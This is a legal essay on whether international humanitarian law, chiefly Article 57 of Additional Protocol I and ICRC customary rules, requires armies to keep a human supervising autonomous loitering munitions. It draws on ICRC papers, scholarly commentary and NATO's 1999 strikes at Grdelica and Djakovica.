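# Human supervision of autonomous weapons as a feasible precaution in attack

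## The rules on precautions and what supervising a weapon involves

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. One of its main treaties, Additional Protocol I of 1977, supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under Article 57 of the protocol, attackers must take precautions to spare civilians. The article does not mention autonomous weapons, and governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about what it requires of an army that launches a weapon able to find and strike targets by itself. They disagree in part about whether the army must keep someone watching who can call off a strike.

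Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, to circle over a stretch of road that enemy troop carriers use until it finds a target. Its software compares sensor data with a stored profile of a troop carrier, and the munition dives when the two match. Forty minutes into the flight, a line of civilian trucks carrying families out of a nearby town turns onto the road. An operator watching the video feed may see mattresses tied to the roofs and send the munition away. If nobody is watching, the munition will spare the trucks only if the software does not match them to the profile.

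The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, has warned of much the same danger. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the example of a weapon meant to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger it.

### The clauses of Article 57

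Paragraph 1, the broadest, requires the parties to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, pointed out that "military operations" includes manoeuvres and troop movements as well as attacks. The duty of care therefore applies during the forty minutes of circling, whether or not the attack itself has begun.

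Paragraph 2 covers only attacks, and its first part applies to those who plan or decide on them. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A commander has to use the best means reasonably available and look for more information when in doubt, but Quéguiner did not read the rule as requiring commanders to get the right result or to own advanced reconnaissance equipment. If time passes between the decision and the strike, the attacker must also update the information, which is important for a weapon that may search for an hour before it finds anything.

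The same people must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. "Means" are weapons and "methods" are ways of using them. Quéguiner gives examples of methods. In the Second World War, Allied air forces bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, in the hope that bombs falling short or long would land in the river rather than on houses. Both measures changed only how the bombs were used. Assigning an operator to watch a munition is a similar measure, but it is possible only if the attacker has chosen a munition that can be watched.

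Under the rule of proportionality, planners must also refrain from launching an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule does not contain the word "feasible", and the ICRC (2020) describes the ban on disproportionate attacks as absolute. An army that cannot supervise its munition may have a good answer to the charge that it neglected a precaution, but that inability does not excuse a disproportionate attack.

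Attackers must cancel an attack, or at least suspend it, once it is apparent that they are aiming at something other than a military objective, that the target has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This duty applies to the people carrying out an attack as well as to its planners, and it is the precaution most obviously relevant to a person supervising a weapon on a screen. Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The need for surprise is often such a circumstance, and a force hunting moving vehicles will usually cite it.

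Under paragraph 3, an attacker who can choose between several objectives for a similar military advantage must attack the one that endangers civilians least. If hitting the carriers in an isolated depot would bring a similar military advantage to hitting them on the road, the depot is the lawful choice. Another paragraph requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air.

Having an operator supervise a weapon does not make an unlawful launch lawful. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack, and so prohibited, if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The question of supervision matters most when the launch was lawful given what the commander knew, but the traffic on the road then changed.

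### What counts as feasible

Article 57 uses "feasible" without defining it. The accepted definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. Its Protocol II, on mines and booby-traps, and Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. States kept this definition when they amended Protocol II in 1996, and the ICRC applies it to Article 57.

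Under the definition, feasibility depends on what the attacker knew and had at the time. It also depends on both military and humanitarian considerations. The military ones may include a radio link that the enemy can detect or a shortage of trained operators, and the humanitarian ones include the number of families likely to use the road. The definition does not set the weight of either, and the ICRC concedes in its online casebook that what is feasible remains controversial in many cases. It lists the importance and urgency of destroying the target among the factors that can affect the answer.

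The standard also depends on the attacker's resources. Quéguiner accepted that the lawfulness of an attack will depend partly on each party's economic and technological development. So supervision may be feasible for an army with satellite links and spare crews but not for an opponent without them, even though the same article binds both. Some lawyers dislike this because it seems to hold the better-equipped side to a stricter law. Quéguiner replied that the rules are meant to protect civilians as far as possible, and that a party able to take great care should not be excused because its enemy cannot.

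### States outside the protocol

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I by June 2025. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel and Turkey never signed it. If a duty to supervise autonomous weapons rested on the treaty alone, it would not bind any of these three states.

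They remain bound by customary international law, which arises when states follow a general practice in the belief that the law requires it. In 2005 the ICRC published a long study of which rules of IHL have reached that status. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, who headed the project, set out the results in the International Review of the Red Cross' *Customary law* (2005). Seven of the rules correspond to Article 57:

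| ICRC rule | Subject | Place in Article 57 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Constant care and all feasible precautions | Paragraph 1, with part of 2(a)(ii) |
| 16 | Verifying targets | 2(a)(i) |
| 17 | Choice of means and methods | 2(a)(ii) |
| 18 | Assessing whether harm would be excessive | 2(a)(iii) |
| 19 | Cancelling or suspending an attack | 2(b) |
| 20 | Advance warning | 2(c) |
| 21 | Choice between objectives | Paragraph 3 |

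The customary rules closely match the treaty but are not identical to it. Rule 19, for instance, requires a party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, while the treaty clause has no such qualifier. Custom also reaches further than the treaty in one respect, since the study found that Rules 15 to 20 also apply in civil wars and that Rule 21 arguably does.

The general duty seems very well established. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Precautions in Attack*, the relevant chapter of the study, found that state practice establishes Rule 15 as custom and that no state had made a reservation to Article 57(1). The study is still only evidence of custom, and a government may dispute its inferences from a particular rule. The definition of "feasible" has further support because the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty register, lists both the United States and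 Israel under the amended Protocol II, so both have accepted the definition at least for mines. Arguing for supervision requires only applying the existing rules to a new weapon, not establishing a new customary rule about operators. The dispute is over whether that application is correct.

### Autonomous weapons and the person in charge

Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) note in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that there is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system. They and the ICRC use nearly the same working definition, a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. A drone that flies itself but waits for a person to pick the target therefore falls outside the definition, as does a missile that locks onto a target someone has already chosen. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet the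 definition. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because the person who lays one does not know who or what will set it off, or when.

Armies can involve people in such strikes to different degrees, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing. If a person must approve each strike and does nothing, the munition keeps circling until it runs out of fuel. A weapon used this way is not autonomous under the definition above, however sophisticated its software. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gave the example of border "sentry" guns that picked out human targets by themselves but needed a person's authorisation to fire.

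A person supervising an autonomous weapon observes the weapon and the target area while it operates, and has the time and means to stop or redirect it. The weapon is still autonomous. It does not need the person's consent to strike, so the strike goes ahead unless the person intervenes. Engineers call this arrangement "human on the loop", and use "human in the loop" when a person must approve each strike.

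When a weapon operates unsupervised, human control ends at launch, after the commander has chosen the area, the duration and the target profile. If the commander chose them carefully, that may well be enough in an empty desert.

The ICRC cited a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the decision to attack to a person. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC reported that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that mines are the main exception to this careful use.

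The degree of human involvement often depends on how a force uses a weapon on a particular occasion. The same munition may have one mode that requires approval and another that does not, and the ICRC warned in 2019 that a software upgrade might be enough to make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous. A rule about precautions governs conduct in a particular attack, so it can address these differences in use in a way that a rule about permitted and forbidden weapons does not.

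### What a supervisor needs

Supervising a weapon requires more than being assigned to it. The ICRC listed three conditions: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening. In August 2019 it put the same list before the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the Geneva body in which parties to the CCW discuss autonomous weapons. It helps to split the mechanism into the connection to the weapon and the weapon's capacity to stop, making four conditions in total, because either can fail while the other works.

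Awareness means that the operator continuously knows what the weapon is doing and what is around it. When the targets are vehicles on a road, the operator needs an image sharp enough to tell a truck from a troop carrier and some indication of which vehicle the munition is about to select. Without a fair idea of what the weapon will do next, the operator also can't judge when to step in.

The time available to the operator runs from when they could notice the mistake to the last moment when a command can still prevent it. The munition's designers control part of this interval. The ICRC raised the option of building in an alert before every attack, with a pause long enough for a person to respond.

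The operator then needs a way to reach the weapon. A munition over a distant road needs a radio or satellite link, which the ICRC describes as "permanent", while a physical switch is enough for a gun on the operator's own ship.

Finally, the weapon must be able to stop its attack safely. Some munitions have no abort function after they begin the final dive, so even a perfect link cannot stop them. Stopping can also be dangerous, because a munition that breaks off its attack still has to go somewhere. As the ICRC observed, an aircraft cannot simply halt in mid-air.

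All four conditions seem to have been present in an incident that NATO described during its 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, and that Quéguiner retold. A pilot had already launched an attack on an enemy radar when he noticed a church near the site. He steered the weapon into some woods, where it exploded. The incident shows that a person can sometimes still protect civilians after launch. It is not evidence of how well people supervise weapons that choose their own targets, because this weapon was not autonomous and the pilot had chosen the radar himself.

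The ICRC called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for countering the unpredictability of these weapons, but said in the same passage that they were not a panacea. People who monitor automatic systems tend to trust them too much, and an operator who meets all four conditions may still fail to stop the munition from hitting the wrong truck.

### The supervision claim and the evidence for it

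Article 57 can require an attacker to keep a person supervising an autonomous weapon if doing so is practicable and would reduce harm to civilians. The duty to take feasible precautions does not require supervision that is impracticable or would not reduce that harm, although other rules may still forbid the attack.

Unlike the human-judgment claim, which holds that IHL requires human judgment in every attack, this supervision claim is conditional, so it needs factual evidence as well as legal argument. The treaty text binds its parties and can show whether its wording leaves room for a duty to supervise, but its drafters did not have loitering munitions in mind. Scholars and advocacy groups argue for different readings of the text, but their readings bind no one. Government statements carry more weight because states make the law and, under the method Henckaerts described, their positions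 in international forums count as practice that can form custom.

Weapons in service are the best evidence of what is practicable. They are weaker evidence of what the law requires, since a navy may keep an operator at the console mainly to avoid shooting down its own aircraft. Many supervised systems also guard ships and bases, where civilians are few and the operator is close by, so their success does not establish that anyone could supervise a munition over a contested road. Incidents and experiments are the most direct evidence of whether supervision would spare civilians. The record of incidents probably overrepresents mistaken strikes, which leave wreckage and sometimes lead to an inquiry, because a strike that an operator stopped in time may leave no public trace.

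## Treaty text: the duty to cancel or suspend an attack

If the operator watching the road sees the mattresses on the trucks, Article 57(2)(b) obliges the army to cancel or suspend the attack. It is less clear whether the clause also obliges the army to have someone watching. The clause does not mention supervision, so a duty to supervise could only be inferred from the idea that an attacker who must stop an attack must also keep the ability to stop it. Whether this inference holds depends on a few words in the clause and on when an autonomous attack begins.

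### The words of the clause

Under the clause, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful because of its target or the expected harm to civilians.

Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive. Fire from an automatic gun guarding a base is therefore an attack, and the gun's crew has the same duty to cancel or suspend it as soldiers on the offensive have.

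The duties in paragraph 2(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the drafters did not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack under 2(b). Quéguiner concluded that 2(b) applies at every level, and above all to the people carrying out the attack, who must act on information that the planners did not have. In one of his examples, an aircrew ordered to destroy a command centre finds that the building displays a protective emblem, such as a red cross. Despite its orders, the crew must hold off, report what it has seen and ask for confirmation, without which it may not attack.

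A supervisor at a screen is in much the same position as that aircrew. Proportionality is harder to judge, because the supervisor may see a family car behind a real troop carrier without knowing how much the carrier matters to the battle. Some commentators have argued that soldiers in a coordinated operation cannot make this judgment and that only those who gave the orders should answer for it. Quéguiner disagreed, arguing that a tank driver about to fire on a bridge who notices fleeing civilians sheltering under it must at least suspend the attack, so that they can leave or a superior can confirm the order. A supervisor probably needs the authority to suspend an attack without asking first, since the munition may strike before anyone replies.

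Cancelling an attack means ending it, and suspending it means pausing it while someone checks. NATO did both on 14 April 1999, after its aircraft had bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo. Planners began to doubt that the vehicles were military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the attack for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look, then cancelled it after reports that civilian vehicles were in the convoy. The pause came late in an attack that killed some 70 to 75 people. According to a committee that reviewed the air campaign in 2000 for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the first bomb fell at about 11:10 and the order to suspend came at around 13:00.

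The words "becomes apparent" are the hardest to interpret because the drafters did not specify to whom. The Canadian Armed Forces' *Rules of Combat* requires soldiers to cancel or suspend an attack if they "become aware" that the target is protected, so the duty depends on what the soldier knows. If the clause means only that, an army that launches a munition and stops monitoring the attack can never breach it, because nobody will learn that the target is protected. On a broader reading, a fact is apparent if someone in the attacker's position would have noticed it by looking. The wording allows either reading, but the narrow one gives armies an incentive to know less. The ICRC avoids that result by pointing to a separate duty to keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

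A munition's software might detect facts that require the attack to be cancelled. For example, it might break off the dive when the sensor data stop matching a troop carrier. This would be a useful safeguard, but the ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that technical features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions.

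### "Everything feasible" in Rule 19

The two words that Rule 19, the customary version of the duty, adds to the treaty clause can help either side of the argument.

The words "everything feasible" in Rule 19 can excuse an attacker. A crew that notices its mistake half a second before impact, with no means of diverting the weapon, has done everything feasible. The treaty clause lacks those words, so on a literal reading the crew's state has broken it. It is hard to believe the drafters intended this, and the ICRC apparently does not think they did. In a March 2019 statement to the GGE (ICRC, 2019), and again in its 2025 paper, it cited the treaty clause and Rule 19 together as the source of a single duty to do everything feasible.

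The same words can also require more of an attacker than the treaty clause, which, read alone, requires nothing until the problem has become apparent. Fitting a radio link and assigning a crew are feasible steps towards being able to stop an attack, so a party that skips them has arguably not done everything feasible to stop it.

A sceptic would answer that feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time, including a munition's lack of a radio link. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute) that states and experts who rely on this argument have not explained whether "at the time" means when the user activates the weapon or when the weapon reaches the target area. The commander may still have a supervised option at activation but may have none forty minutes later, when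 the munition is over the road.

### When an autonomous attack begins

The definition of an attack does not include a starting point. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, but a munition can search for an hour before it strikes. Boulanin and colleagues listed several possible starting points: when someone programs the targeting parameters, when someone activates the weapon, or when the weapon reaches its area and starts to search.

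One way to choose between them is to ask when the attack directly endangers a person or object. That could be as late as when the munition selects a particular truck, or as early as activation. From activation on, the munition compares whatever it detects with the target profile, so everything in its area is potentially at risk.

The other way is to look for the human act that sets off the attack, as states did with mines. The amended Protocol II to the CCW bans the "indiscriminate use" of mines and defines this by how someone places them, not by what happens when a vehicle drives over one. Activating an autonomous weapon is probably the nearest equivalent to placing a mine. Boulanin and colleagues allowed a possible exception when the user activates the weapon far away and it starts searching only on arrival.

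In 2025 the ICRC took the position that an autonomous weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and strikes a particular person or object, and that each attack begins when the weapon is activated. Its main reason is that people must make the legal assessments, and an active weapon needs no further human decision. On this view, someone who activates a munition that can strike four times has begun up to four attacks with one command, and each must be lawful separately. The ICRC acknowledges that others see it differently. In a 2019 working paper for the GGE, quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, the United States suggested that activating a weapon "might not constitute an 'attack' at all" and that a single firing might be only one part of a larger attack.

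If the attack begins at activation, the duty to cancel applies for all forty minutes that the munition is over the road. If the attack begins only when the munition selects a truck, it may last a few seconds, which leaves almost no time to cancel it.

However, the later start helps the attacker less than it seems to. Until the attack begins, the army is still preparing it, so it must verify the target, keep its information up to date and take constant care. An army that dates the attack from the munition's final dive would have to explain how it verified a truck that nobody had seen. It might say that it verified the target in advance through the target profile, but that answer weakens the longer the munition flies.

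An attack may end when someone deactivates the weapon, when the weapon runs out of ammunition or when it stops searching. Suppose the operator pauses the munition, changes the target profile and sends it back to the road. Boulanin and colleagues thought new instructions of this kind might amount to a new attack, which would presumably need fresh legal assessments. Merely resuming a suspended attack might not require them.

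### From stopping an attack to being able to stop it

The ICRC's March 2019 statement contains the fullest version of the inference. It starts from the premise that attackers must stay aware of changing circumstances and adapt to them, even after deciding to attack. The duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack expresses this premise. According to the ICRC, the rule's "practical effect" is that weapon systems must remain under human supervision and must allow the user, where feasible, to cancel, suspend or modify an attack until it is carried out.

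According to the statement, constant supervision of both the weapon and the target area "may be required" for this, and the link to the weapon should let the user adjust the criteria for striking as well as cancel the attack. An operator who sees refugees on one stretch of road could, for instance, remove that stretch from the search area and let the munition keep searching elsewhere.

The ICRC acknowledged that autonomy in selecting and attacking targets may make some precautions unfeasible, and asked states how they understood the relationship between autonomy and precautions. In the ICRC's own view, using an autonomous weapon that does not allow the user to cancel or suspend an attack "would likely be unlawful" where there is a reasonable likelihood that circumstances will change enough to make the attack unlawful.

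The "practical effect" goes much further than the threshold, which is all the supervision claim needs. The words "where feasible" qualify the duty to permit cancellation but not the duty to supervise, so taken literally, it requires every weapon to be supervised all the time. The threshold applies only to weapons that nobody can stop, and only where a change that matters is reasonably likely. A munition sent to search for carriers in a fenced desert depot for five minutes would probably pass, but the same munition circling for an hour beside a town that people are fleeing probably would not. According to the statement, the danger of a violation grows as the gap between activation and strike lengthens and as the surroundings become more variable.

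Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended "if" certain facts become apparent. Read alone, it could imply a duty to be able to stop the attack, or it could apply only if someone happens to learn those facts. A driver's duty to stop at red lights is of the first kind, since having removed the brakes is no excuse for failing to stop. A witness's duty to report a crime is of the second kind, since it does not require anyone to patrol the streets looking for crimes.

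The surrounding text suggests that the duty to cancel includes a duty to watch for reasons to cancel. Quéguiner argued that the duty of constant care, which introduces the article, has legal force of its own. An army that deliberately avoided finding out who was in the target area would struggle to show constant care. The ICRC added in 2025 that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution on their own. The duty to cancel continues after those instructions are issued, and it would have little purpose if a commander could meet every obligation at launch.

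The ICRC's later paper also partly supports the sceptics. In it, the ICRC says that designers need to let users monitor and deactivate autonomous weapons, but it allows weapons without these controls if they have an effective way to destroy or neutralise themselves and a backup that deactivates them. That exception is hard to reconcile with the 2019 claim that weapons must remain under supervision. It is compatible with the threshold, because a weapon that switches itself off after a few minutes leaves less time for the situation to change.

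### Weapons that nobody can recall

One objection to reading the duty to cancel as a duty to keep control until impact is that it would make most artillery illegal. Armies have always used weapons they cannot call back. A gun crew cannot stop a shell in flight, and a fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself to a target its crew has picked, may not accept any command after launch. These weapons are lawful, and merely firing them does not breach Article 57.

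This is a good argument against the "practical effect" in its literal form, but a much weaker one against the threshold. The gun crew's commander has chosen a particular target, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two, so the commander's assessment has little time to go out of date. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which vehicle will trigger the strike, or exactly where and when. The ICRC relies on this difference to argue that such weapons create compliance problems that are absent, or less severe, when a person chooses a specific target at a specific time.

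The reply combines a known target with a short delay, but the two do not always go together. A cruise missile aimed at a known factory can fly for an hour or more, and the morning shift may arrive before the missile does. By the reasoning behind the ICRC's threshold, firing it just before the shift starts, without any means of recall, would raise a similar problem, although the missile is not autonomous. Conversely, a ship's gun that selects incoming missiles by itself may complete the attack within seconds of activation. The important factor is the likelihood of a relevant change, which autonomy often increases, mainly because the user has not fixed the target and the search can take a long time.

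Mines are a harder case for the supervision claim. The person who lays a mine does not choose its victim and cannot stop the explosion, which may come years later. Yet states wrote special rules for mines rather than treating the duty to cancel as a ban on them. In 1907 they required certain naval mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them. The 1996 version of Protocol II includes fencing and monitoring requirements and limits how long some mines may stay active. In 1997 most states went further and banned anti-personnel mines.

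A sceptic can argue that the general duty never required armies to keep the ability to stop a weapon, because if it had, the special rules would have been unnecessary. A supporter of the supervision claim can point out that the special rules had the same purpose as the general duty, since fences and time limits reduce the chance that a weapon will strike someone after circumstances change. The history seems to leave the meaning of Article 57 open, but it shows that states noticed the danger of weapons outside their users' control long before loitering munitions existed, and that they often preferred explicit rules to relying on inference from general ones.

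### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, at about 11:40 a.m., a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO described the bridge as part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. A five-carriage passenger train was crossing it. The first bomb cut one carriage in half, and a second bomb also hit parts of the train. At least ten people died and at least fifteen were injured.

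The person controlling the bombs was watching the bridge on a screen about five inches wide. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, told reporters the next day that the pilot had been concentrating on the aim point and saw a flash of movement with "less than a second to go". By then, Clark said, the bomb was locked and the pilot could not divert it.

A German critic, Ekkehard Wenz, later challenged this account in a technical report on the cockpit video. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cited a German newspaper report that NATO had shown the video at three times its real speed, which made the train seem to come into view faster than it did. A NATO spokesman said analysts sped up the tapes because they had so many to watch. The ICTY committee examined both versions and concluded that, even on Wenz's estimate, the controller probably had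 less than seven or eight seconds to react, in a fast aircraft over hostile territory and with other tasks to perform. It found that the train came into view only after the first bomb was in flight, and that nobody had targeted it deliberately.

The first bomb shows that a live view of the target is of little use without enough time, because the controller had one and still did not recognise the train soon enough to act. The failure was partly one of attention. Clark invited reporters to stare at the aim point to see how easily a person might miss the train. A supervisor whose screen draws the eye to the selected vehicle could miss the family beside it in the same way. Amnesty International argued that there was a better opportunity before the first launch, when the attacking aircraft or another one could have flown over the area to check for trains.

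The second bomb is harder to defend, because the controller knew that the first had hit a train and had an opportunity to stop before releasing another. The aircraft circled back, and the controller aimed at the opposite end of the bridge. Clark explained that the controller believed the mission was still to destroy it. Smoke and cloud hid the fact that the wrecked train had slid forward. Amnesty International concluded that going ahead appeared to violate the duty to cancel or suspend, unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths, which NATO had not argued. The ICTY committee was divided over whether the controller had been reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate.

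That recommendation is weak evidence of what Article 57 requires. The committee was deciding whether to open criminal investigations, and a state can fail to take a feasible precaution without anyone committing a crime. The aircraft was also reportedly American, and the United States is not a party to the protocol, so its duty to cancel would come from customary law. Rule 19's "everything feasible" standard would probably excuse the controller's failure to divert the first bomb, but it does little to excuse the decision to drop the second.

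Neither bomb at Grdelica chose its own target, so the strike is evidence about whether people have time to intervene rather than about autonomy. If an autonomous munition hits a truck one second after selecting it, the operator is no better able to stop the attack than the controller at Grdelica was. Supervision that satisfies the ICRC's description would need a longer interval, which a designer can sometimes provide.

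### What the text settles

The treaty text establishes that legal decisions about an attack continue after launch. If an operator supervising a munition sees that the targeted vehicles are carrying families and can still divert the munition, the attack must stop, whatever the commander ordered at launch.

Whether the army had to provide that operator is still disputed. Boulanin and colleagues found that some states and experts read the duty of constant care as indirectly requiring some form of direct supervision of autonomous weapons, with the possibility of intervening. Others answered that the law requires only what is feasible, and that commanders can meet it by assessing the weapon's foreseeable effects beforehand and considering alternatives. The ICRC wants a new treaty that would require effective supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Opponents can take this as a sign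 that existing law does not clearly require them. The ICRC says that its proposals follow from existing rules, but that states disagree about those rules and would benefit from writing them down.

The clause best supports the supervision claim when an army already has the means to supervise and gives them up. Suppose the munition over the road has a working video link and a trained crew, but the commander orders the crew to switch off the feed and do something else, even though civilians are likely to use the road within the hour. The commander has given up a practicable chance to notice them, and it would be difficult to call that constant care or "everything feasible". The clause supports the claim much less if the munition never had a link, because there is no operator to whom anything could become apparent and nobody could cancel or suspend the attack. The complaint then has to be that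 the army should have chosen a different weapon.

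## Treaty text: the duty to choose the weapon that spares civilians

If a munition never had a video link, the army that used it can say that nobody could have called it back once it was in the air. Critics then have to examine the earlier choice of that munition for that road, which is governed by Article 57(2)(a)(ii). That clause requires anyone planning or deciding on an attack to take every feasible precaution "in the choice of means and methods", so as to prevent incidental harm to civilians or at least keep it to a minimum.

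Basing a duty of supervision on this clause avoids some of the problems with basing it on the duty to cancel. The clause concerns what planners can expect before the launch, so it does not require anything to become apparent to anyone. It also matters less whether feasibility depends on the circumstances at activation or at the strike, because planners choose a weapon while a supervised one, if they have it, is still an option. But the clause does not specify which weapons they must compare, or how much military advantage they must give up to spare a civilian.

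Sceptics can argue that this duty covers only "incidental" harm, a term military lawyers usually apply to bystanders near a lawful target. A family whose truck the software mistakes for a troop carrier is not a bystander in this sense, because the weapon aimed at the truck itself. On this reading, mistaken identity falls under the duty to verify targets in Article 57(2)(a)(i) rather than the duty governing the choice of weapon.

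This point helps the attacker little, because the duty to verify also requires "everything feasible". *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) defends the legality of autonomous weapons, but argues that an army may not rely on such a weapon alone if other means of identifying the target are militarily feasible and would measurably improve the result. It gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that scouts the area before the launch. An operator watching the munition's video feed is arguably another such means.

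### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC applied the clause to autonomous weapons in its position paper of October 2025. It later reissued the paper with an executive summary, dating the new version December 2025 and putting it online in March 2026. In August, the ICRC (2026) still referred readers to that version in a working paper for the GGE.

In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify omitting a feasible precaution that would reduce the risk to civilians, even if only a different weapon or tactic would have made that precaution practicable. If a commander could feasibly have used a weapon that a person could stop, the commander therefore cannot justify leaving an autonomous munition unwatched on the ground that it strikes too quickly for anyone to intervene. The ICRC applies the same reasoning to warnings. If an autonomous weapon makes it impossible to warn civilians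 and another weapon does not, the attacker may have to use the other one.

The ICRC concludes that the rules on precautions may require an attacker to use a different weapon, possibly a non-autonomous one, if this would minimise civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike. It also concludes that an attacker with several autonomous weapons may have to prefer one that allows rapid intervention and deactivation. This second conclusion is closer to the claim that human supervision is a feasible precaution, because the attacker still uses an autonomous weapon, but one that a person can stop.

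Both conclusions contain the word "may", so they are more cautious than the ICRC's 2019 statement that weapons must remain under human supervision. They also depend on the facts of each attack. If a threat arrives within seconds, a slower weapon is not an alternative, and the ICRC's argument does not require its use.

Schmitt and Thurnher, who disagree with the ICRC about much else, support it on this point. They called the duty to choose the least harmful means "the key to the controversy over autonomous weapon systems". If an army expects an autonomous weapon to harm civilians more than a human-controlled one would, they wrote, the law forbids the autonomous weapon unless the human-controlled one would lower the probability of success or pose a significant risk to its operator. They offered this as a reason not to ban autonomous weapons, since the existing rule already excludes the worst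 uses. In *Feasible Precautions in Attack and Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, concluded that the rules on precautions raise valid concerns but that many uses of autonomous weapons will probably be lawful. This is consistent with the earlier argument, because often no better weapon will be available.

### Which weapons count as alternatives

The dispute is over whether to compare the chosen weapon with weapons that the attacker did not use. On a narrow view, the chosen weapon is one of the circumstances, and the attacker must take only the precautions that are practicable with it. The commander of a munition without a link can limit the search area, the duration and the target profile, but cannot supervise the flight, so on this view Article 57 does not require supervision. On a broad view, planners must consider supervision before they choose a weapon, and they cannot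 rely on a limitation that they chose themselves.

The text favours the broad view, because a duty to take precautions "in the choice of means" would require nothing if lawyers always treated the choice as already made. Bruun and colleagues also listed the availability of other means or methods of achieving the same advantage among the circumstances that determine whether a precaution is feasible, and found that states widely share this general approach. The broad view still needs a limit, because no commander has every existing weapon to choose from.

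The comparison is easiest when one munition has both a supervised and an unsupervised mode, since the commander only has to select a setting and assign a crew. It is nearly as easy when the unit has a second type of munition in the same store. If the only supervised munition belongs to another brigade, whether it counts as an available alternative may depend on who is deciding. A platoon leader can't borrow it, but a divisional headquarters can order the transfer. In a 2019 paper for the GGE, which Bruun and colleagues cite, the United States said that a commander with the authority to direct the necessary resources might decide whether a precaution is feasible. Higher commanders have more alternatives to choose from. An army therefore can't avoid the comparison on the ground that a junior officer had only one weapon, if headquarters planned the attack and could have supplied another.

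Lawyers had much the same argument about precision-guided bombs. Many held that an army could use any lawful weapon as long as the expected harm to civilians was not excessive, and Australia's 1994 military manual left the choice between guided and unguided bombs to the commander. Under a stricter view, an army need not buy guided bombs, but it must use the ones it has when this is practicable and would spare civilians. It may still hold back scarce ones for a coming battle in a city, where they would save more lives. The stricter view fits Article 57 better because the ban on excessive harm is a separate rule, and the duty to choose weapons carefully would add nothing to it if every choice that avoided excessive harm were enough.

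*Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, observed that the interpretation of IHL becomes more demanding for an attacker as weapons become more precise. Video links could have a similar effect, because an army that routinely flies munitions with a link will find it harder to explain why it launched one without a link.

The argument is weakest against a state that never acquired a weapon anyone could supervise. Bruun and colleagues reported on a November 2022 workshop in Stockholm where 27 legal experts discussed the question. They generally accepted that the duty to take feasible precautions in attack does not, on its face, cover the development of a weapon. But some argued that a state could comply with that duty, and particularly with the duty to cancel an attack, only if its developers preserved the user's ability to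 intervene. Others regarded built-in safeguards only as characteristics of a weapon, which a commander must consider when choosing between weapons. Their view implies that an army may use a weapon without such safeguards in some limited circumstances.

That gives states an incentive to buy only unsupervised munitions, because they could then avoid the duty to choose supervised ones. Article 36 of the protocol partly addresses this by obliging states to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes for autonomous weapons. But the reviewer assesses whether the state may lawfully use the weapon, not whether it could have bought a safer one. A munition without a link would probably pass if the reviewer restricted it to places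 without civilians.

### What the alternative has to offer

The clause requires an army to use a supervised weapon in a particular attack only if the army has one available, expects it to cause less harm to civilians, and can use it without an unacceptable military disadvantage.

An army may have a weapon that is not available for use. For example, it cannot use a supervised munition if every trained operator is busy. The competing task is not always purely military. In Schmitt and Thurnher's scouting example, sending the aircraft ahead might be unfeasible because it is needed against more valuable targets, or because it is more likely to prevent civilian casualties elsewhere.

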